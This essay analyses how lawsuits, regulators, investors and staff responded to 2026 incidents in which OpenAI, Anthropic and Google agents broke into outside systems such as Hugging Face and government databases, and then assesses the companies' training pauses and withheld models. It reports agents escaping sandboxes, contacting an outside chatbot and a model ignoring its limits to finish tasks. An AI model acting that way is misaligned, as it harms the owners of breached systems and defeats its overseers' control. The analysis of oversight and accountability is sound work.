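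Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of voluntary honesty than Google's. Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs, found three break-ins and announced them, and KTVU mentions no victim or reporter who forced the announcement. But it came nine days after OpenAI's, so what happened at OpenAI may have prompted the search. Google disclosed its break-ins only after a journalist asked. It may have known about them for months, or it may have found them only when the question led it to check its records.

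The table also leaves out most of what happened at OpenAI. California's complaint lists Australian government websites, the software library RubyGems and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, among those involved. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that the complaint also describes unauthorised access to foreign government databases of sensitive health information. The two news reports don't say when these incidents happened or when OpenAI learned of them.

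On 16 September OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers the first reports under it. In early October Sam Altman said OpenAI would disclose more incidents, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). If California's count of more than 80 incidents is right, OpenAI had made only about a third of them public by mid-November.

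Many of the 80 incidents may be trivial, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents than one that doesn't look. If the press and the courts punish whichever company reports the most incidents, companies will learn to search less. However, Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed break-outs weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them.

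### Consequences by December

State attorneys general acted first. On 4 August, MLex reported that 15 of them had told OpenAI to keep all its records of the attack (*US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). In September, senators from both parties sent the company separate demands for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Republican, asked 16 questions and called it reckless that OpenAI had continued testing after detecting the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). At the end of September, an official confirmed that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers.

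Another lawsuit that month asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

In November, California became the first state to sue over the attacks. Its lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to prevent the break-ins and obstructing the investigation. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with "self-serving blog posts", publicly available information and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has cooperated and will continue to.

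If the court fined both OpenAI entities $2,500 for each of 80 violations, they would pay $400,000. If OpenAI's revenue is $50 billion a year, it earns $400,000 in about four minutes. If the court instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed as a violation, the penalty would be $88 million, or about 15 hours of revenue.

No fine over the break-ins appears to have followed by early December, and no large customer is publicly known to have cancelled a contract because of them. Meanwhile, the two companies that depend most on AI were growing very fast:

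| Company | Measure | Amount | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Revenue, July to September | $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Annualised revenue at 31 October | $81 billion | Company filing |
| Anthropic | Value at its share sale in November | $1.5 trillion, counting staff share options | Price investors paid |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue in October | $50 billion | One unnamed source |
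| OpenAI | Value sought in its latest funding round | $1.25 trillion | Press reports, unconfirmed |

The Anthropic figures come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), and the OpenAI figures come from The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI declined to comment on its figures. In September, Axios, also citing unnamed sources, had put OpenAI's annual revenue near $70 billion, so even the $50 billion figure is uncertain.

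Anthropic's share sale was the largest on record, and the shares rose another 17% on their first day, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic had warned buyers in its prospectus that AI might behave unpredictably and outpace people's ability to oversee it. Investors' estimates of the company's value did fall from as much as $2 trillion in early October to around $1.3 trillion a month later, but The Paypers links this to a briefing on Anthropic's finances and a fall in technology shares.

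If the break-ins hurt either company commercially, the effect was too small to stand out. We can't rule out an effect, because both companies might have grown even faster without the break-ins. We also can't do an event study of July, because neither company had listed shares then.

### Did reputation work?

An optimist could say that society's incentives worked in these cases. OpenAI published a detailed account of its own mistakes, let outside researchers read its agents' private reasoning and changed how it runs tests. Anthropic searched for break-ins and reported them. The companies also delayed some of their work, though no court had ordered them to.

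There is some evidence that the reforms helped. In July, OpenAI took about eight days to notice anything wrong after the break-in at Hugging Face began. On 20 September, another agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI noticed within minutes. But according to California, the run did not stop automatically and continued for two hours until someone intervened.

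A pessimist would reply that all of this came after the attack. Fear of a scandal is supposed to make a company careful beforehand, but OpenAI's staff let the tests continue after the June alert and restart after the July crash. Most of the disclosures also came late, and the companies' businesses hardly suffered.

I find the pessimist more convincing on prevention and the optimist on what happened afterwards. A company has a strong reason to explain itself once the victim has announced the attack, but much less reason to stop a test because of a strange alert that nobody outside the company knows about.

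Customers had good reasons for not punishing the companies. The July attack didn't affect OpenAI's customers' data or interrupt its service. A customer who did object would have had trouble finding a supplier with a better record, because Anthropic, Google and Meta had also reported break-ins. Since every major company had the same fault, none of them was at much of a disadvantage, and other organisations were still at risk of being broken into.

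Outsiders with the right to inspect the companies could supply some of this missing pressure. On 16 November, the day California sued, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, including METR, to assess its models during training and internal use. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but argues that they will have less access than the employee-level access Altman promised in September. One of the groups, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a finding.

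## The pauses and withheld models of autumn 2026

After the break-ins, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training and held back new models, although no court or regulator had ordered them to. Their decisions are the strongest recent evidence that leading developers restrain themselves. The strength of this evidence depends on what each company stopped, because news reports used "pause" to mean stopping the training of a model, its sale or its use by the company's own staff.

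### What OpenAI stopped

On 18 August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days later it began releasing its flagship, GPT-6 Astra, so the pause can't have delayed that model for long.

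In early September, Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing AI development alongside other leading developers, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI paused training on its own, after an agent escaped during training on 20 September and the company disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. Beaumont's Associated Press report, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, quotes the company's promise to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

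It is unclear when OpenAI's September pause ended. *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November, describes the pause in the past tense but gives no end date. If the pause was over by then, it lasted less than ten weeks, and perhaps much less. OpenAI says it stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models "at a real competitive cost", but it hasn't given a figure. It kept selling its existing products.

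On 28 September OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October, after its own researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model was more persistent in completing tasks, but OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's staff found a fault in GPT-6.1 Astra before launch and the company withheld the model, which is how a release decision should go on the optimistic view. Google's reviewers had also found a fault in Bard before its launch, but Google's leaders launched it anyway. One difference is that paying customers would have noticed GPT-6.1 Astra's fault. A business that gives an agent access to its files doesn't want the agent to ignore its limits to finish a job. As in Tsoy's model, the seller would have borne part of the harm. OpenAI also had GPT-6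 Astra to sell in the meantime.

Outsiders can check whether OpenAI is selling GPT-6.1 Astra, but not whether it is training a model. The groups that now assess its models from the inside didn't sign their agreements until November.

### What Anthropic delayed

In September, Amodei (2026) called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing didn't mean halting training. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law along these lines and disclosed several delays at Anthropic.

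Anthropic's delay in training its next model got the most attention. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve the model's alignment, and it will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

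Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect attempted misuse. It limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on both decisions but treats the six weeks as a delay to the model's release. The passage he quotes doesn't include a length for either decision.

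Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try out a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. It can use the model for other things in the meantime.

| Decision | What stopped | For how long | Who could check |
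|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, and until 28 August for the largest run | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Probably under ten weeks | OpenAI's staff |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Open-ended | Anyone |
| Anthropic, next model | Start of pretraining | At least six weeks | Staff and embedded evaluators |
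| Anthropic, new frontier models | General release | Until the classifiers improve | Anyone, except for the reason |
| Anthropic, one frontier model | Full use by employees | Unknown | Staff and embedded evaluators |
| Anthropic, future models | Use in capabilities research | 14 days each | Staff and embedded evaluators |

The evaluators inside Anthropic come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, according to Johnson. With access like an employee's, they could confirm that a training run hadn't started, but it would be harder to confirm why. Large engineering projects often run late, and a company whose chips or data weren't ready could describe an ordinary delay as a safety measure.

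Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic had also assigned dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These moves are harder to explain by a desire for good publicity alone, because Anthropic could have announced a delay without reassigning so many skilled people.

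### How much a short delay slows a company

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its closest rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. He thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, and six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

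The delay looks smaller when compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. Anthropic had invited METR to review its internal data and interview its staff, and METR published its findings a few weeks before the November essay. According to ABC News, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

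At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in a year as it used to make in two. If the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, the company would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. The delay should slow progress less than that, because Anthropic postponed one training run and can keep improving the models it already has.

The 14-day wait is also short, and mostly tests whether such a rule is workable. If Anthropic trained a model that advanced the frontier every three months, it would be unable to use its newest model in capabilities research about 15% of the time, and could use the previous one meanwhile. For the law he proposes, Amodei has in mind a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. On the same schedule, a 60-day wait would rule out the newest model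 two thirds of the time, and a 90-day wait almost all the time. A wait that long could really slow the process in which each model helps to build its successor.

### The flotation and the share price

Anthropic announced all of this eleven days after its shares began trading on 19 November. By then it had sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, and Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reports that it raised another $26 billion in a private sale at the same time. The training run had been due to start in November, so Anthropic probably decided to delay it around the time of the flotation.

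On 30 November the shares rose 15.9%, from $91.88 to $106.45. This added roughly $190 billion to the company's market value, if we estimate the number of shares from the market value given in CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Some headlines connected the rise to the delay. If investors do reward a company for waiting, competition should worry us much less than the earlier cases suggest.

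An event study would first remove the effect of the wider market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45% that day. If Anthropic's shares normally moved in line with the index, the abnormal return would be about 14.4%. But nobody knows how they normally move, because 30 November was only their seventh day of trading.

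Large moves were also common. The shares gained 17% on their first day, fell below $83 on 24 November, touched $73.85 the next day, and rose 11% on Friday 27 November. The 15.9% rise, which would be extraordinary for most large companies, was Anthropic's third double-digit gain in its first seven days. CNA dates the start of the rally to 25 November, five days before the essay.

Index funds were also buying on 30 November. An index fund has to hold the shares in its index, and MSCI, whose indexes many funds follow, was adding Anthropic at the close of trading that day. MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* reports that about 376 million shares traded, 80 million more than in an average session. At the closing price, the extra shares were worth about $8.5 billion.

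That buying doesn't fully explain the rise either. Investors had known about MSCI's decision for more than a week, so those who expected it to lift the price could have bought earlier. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) points out that SpaceX's shares fell nearly 7% on the day they joined the Nasdaq 100 index. If index funds had pushed Anthropic's price up only temporarily, we would also expect it to fall back afterwards, but it reached a record $122.18 on 3 December. (More index purchases were expected by then, so even this isn't conclusive.)

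Other news may also have moved the shares. Nolan describes weekend rumours that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to break encryption, which the company hadn't confirmed and some experts doubted. Morningstar's *Anthropic's stock keeps rising* (2026) mentions an expected cybersecurity announcement and a new recommendation that week to buy the shares. The timing of the rise doesn't show which news caused it, since the shares were up about 7% at the opening, after the essay came out, and gained about another 8% before the close.

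We therefore can't infer from one day's return whether investors liked the delay. The delay could have lowered the shares by 5%, costing shareholders about $60 billion, while everything else raised them by 22%. But the rise makes it unlikely that investors saw the delay as a disaster. Ygal Arounian, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, expected no "material impacts" on revenue unless the delays grew longer, and thought investors had already allowed for short ones. If they had, we wouldn't expect the announcement to move the price much.

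A longer delay would be a better test, especially if a rival released a stronger model in the meantime. If all of Anthropic's growth came from new models and each arrived six weeks late, its revenue on any given date would be about 16% lower, assuming last summer's growth rate. Investors evidently don't expect such a shortfall, but they might after a six-month delay.

### Why the companies held back

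Several pressures acted on the companies at once, and the timing of events only partly shows which pressure led to which decision. The recent incidents are the most convincing cause of OpenAI's September pause. Altman had wanted to slow down alongside other companies, and OpenAI stopped on its own only after another agent escaped. The company also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra the day before AI executives met President Trump in Washington, when releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been awkward.

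Amodei says fear of the technology convinced him. In September he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He worried that within six to twelve months, a similar swarm of more capable agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

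He also said he hadn't favoured a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He compared it to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do show how things go wrong, so researchers can use the extra time. Microsoft's delay of Recall likewise made sense because its engineers had problems to fix.

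This fits Shah's argument that the prospect of a shared catastrophe makes developers careful. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, that effect weakens when a team cares who wins, and Amodei cares a great deal. He rejects a complete halt partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He is willing to give up six weeks of a lead over China, but not all of it.

Employees are another possible cause. OpenAI's researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic, some arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. On the day of the flotation, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety,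 a research and advocacy group, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

Staff may be a better check than customers because they know more and are harder to replace. But many of them own shares, so they lose money if a delay hurts the company. Mint's *Anthropic shares jump 10%, extend winning run to 6th day* reports that up to 303 million shares belonging to employees and early investors, worth about $32 billion at the 30 November price, become available for sale on 15 December. The sales could weaken the staff's influence if the richest critics leave, or strengthen it because people who have sold their shares can afford to object.

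Both companies could also expect new rules. The Democrats won the House in November after a campaign marked by anger at AI and data centres, and their House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make AI regulation a priority. A company that has already slowed down is more persuasive when it testifies to Congress about new laws. Johnson thinks the delay was also partly meant to nudge other developers into calling for a larger halt.

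Public investors had little direct power over the decision. Mint's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq 100* (2026) cites Forbes as saying that the shares sold to the public don't carry voting control, so shareholders who want faster releases can sell their shares but can't replace the managers. The effect of a pause on a company that still needs money is less clear. Morningstar relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. Investors were reportedly worried about its valuation and its ability to raise cash, but the report doesn't link the cut to the pause.

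### The race to the top

Amodei thinks one careful company can make the others more careful. He calls this a race to the top. For example, when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the press have the same effect.

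Commitments to admit outside evaluators provide some evidence for this. In September, Anthropic committed to letting them work inside the company. OpenAI then made a similar promise, which it had partly kept by mid-November. Anthropic's pledge to pause was also supposed to spread, but Anthropic dropped it when competitors raced ahead. The difference may be the cost, since a rival can admit a few evaluators without losing customers but would lose sales by copying a long pause.

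Amodei admits that Anthropic has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practices and one towards extremely powerful AI, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" in the first race badly inadequate, so he thinks it is making a poor trade. He also notes that Amodei concedes a company can still influence others from second place, which weakens the case for having to lead.

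Mowshowitz is uneasy about the recruitment example too. Candidates who want a job at Anthropic know what it likes to hear, so they may exaggerate how much a safety practice mattered to them. Rivals would then copy the practice because of a false signal. He thinks the results are usually good anyway.

The plainest objection to Anthropic's delay is that Anthropic set its length and will decide when to end it. Neither Nolan nor Lotz mentions a test that the company must pass before it starts training in January. The embedded evaluators may know whether its security has improved, but they can't make the company wait. Critics of Altman raise a similar point about responsibility. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wishes there were someone who could do something about it. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which had just paused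 alone, though the company also says it is "imperative" to keep building smarter AI.

Amodei wants the law to govern part of the decision. He suggested slowing development either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of ability without matching safeguards. He prefers the second because a company could then speed up by making its models safer. Johnson reports that Amodei would let a federal centre for AI standards decide when a pause is warranted.

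Rules like these could protect the companies that already lead. If evaluators and licensed testing cost $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than a tenth of 1% of its annualised revenue on them, while a company with $100 million in revenue would spend half. A waiting period that applied equally to everyone would also tend to preserve the companies' current ranking. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means shaping the rules to benefit itself.

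Some of Amodei's other positions count against that explanation. Mowshowitz quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for the opposite. Amodei also thinks liability can't ensure safety by itself, and Mowshowitz agrees because "the incentives do not line up". Limiting the rules to the most powerful models would spare most small companies, though not a new one trying to catch up with the leaders.

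OpenAI wants common standards because, it complains, it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable ones. Choi and colleagues' model would predict this motive. To help set such standards, OpenAI has published its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next words. OpenAI proposes using such scores, with other tests, to set thresholds that no developer may cross until it can show sufficient safeguards.

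If every developer published comparable scores, developers could use them to check on each other during a joint slowdown. Without an agreement to slow down, the scores would mainly show who is ahead, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing that can make a race more dangerous.
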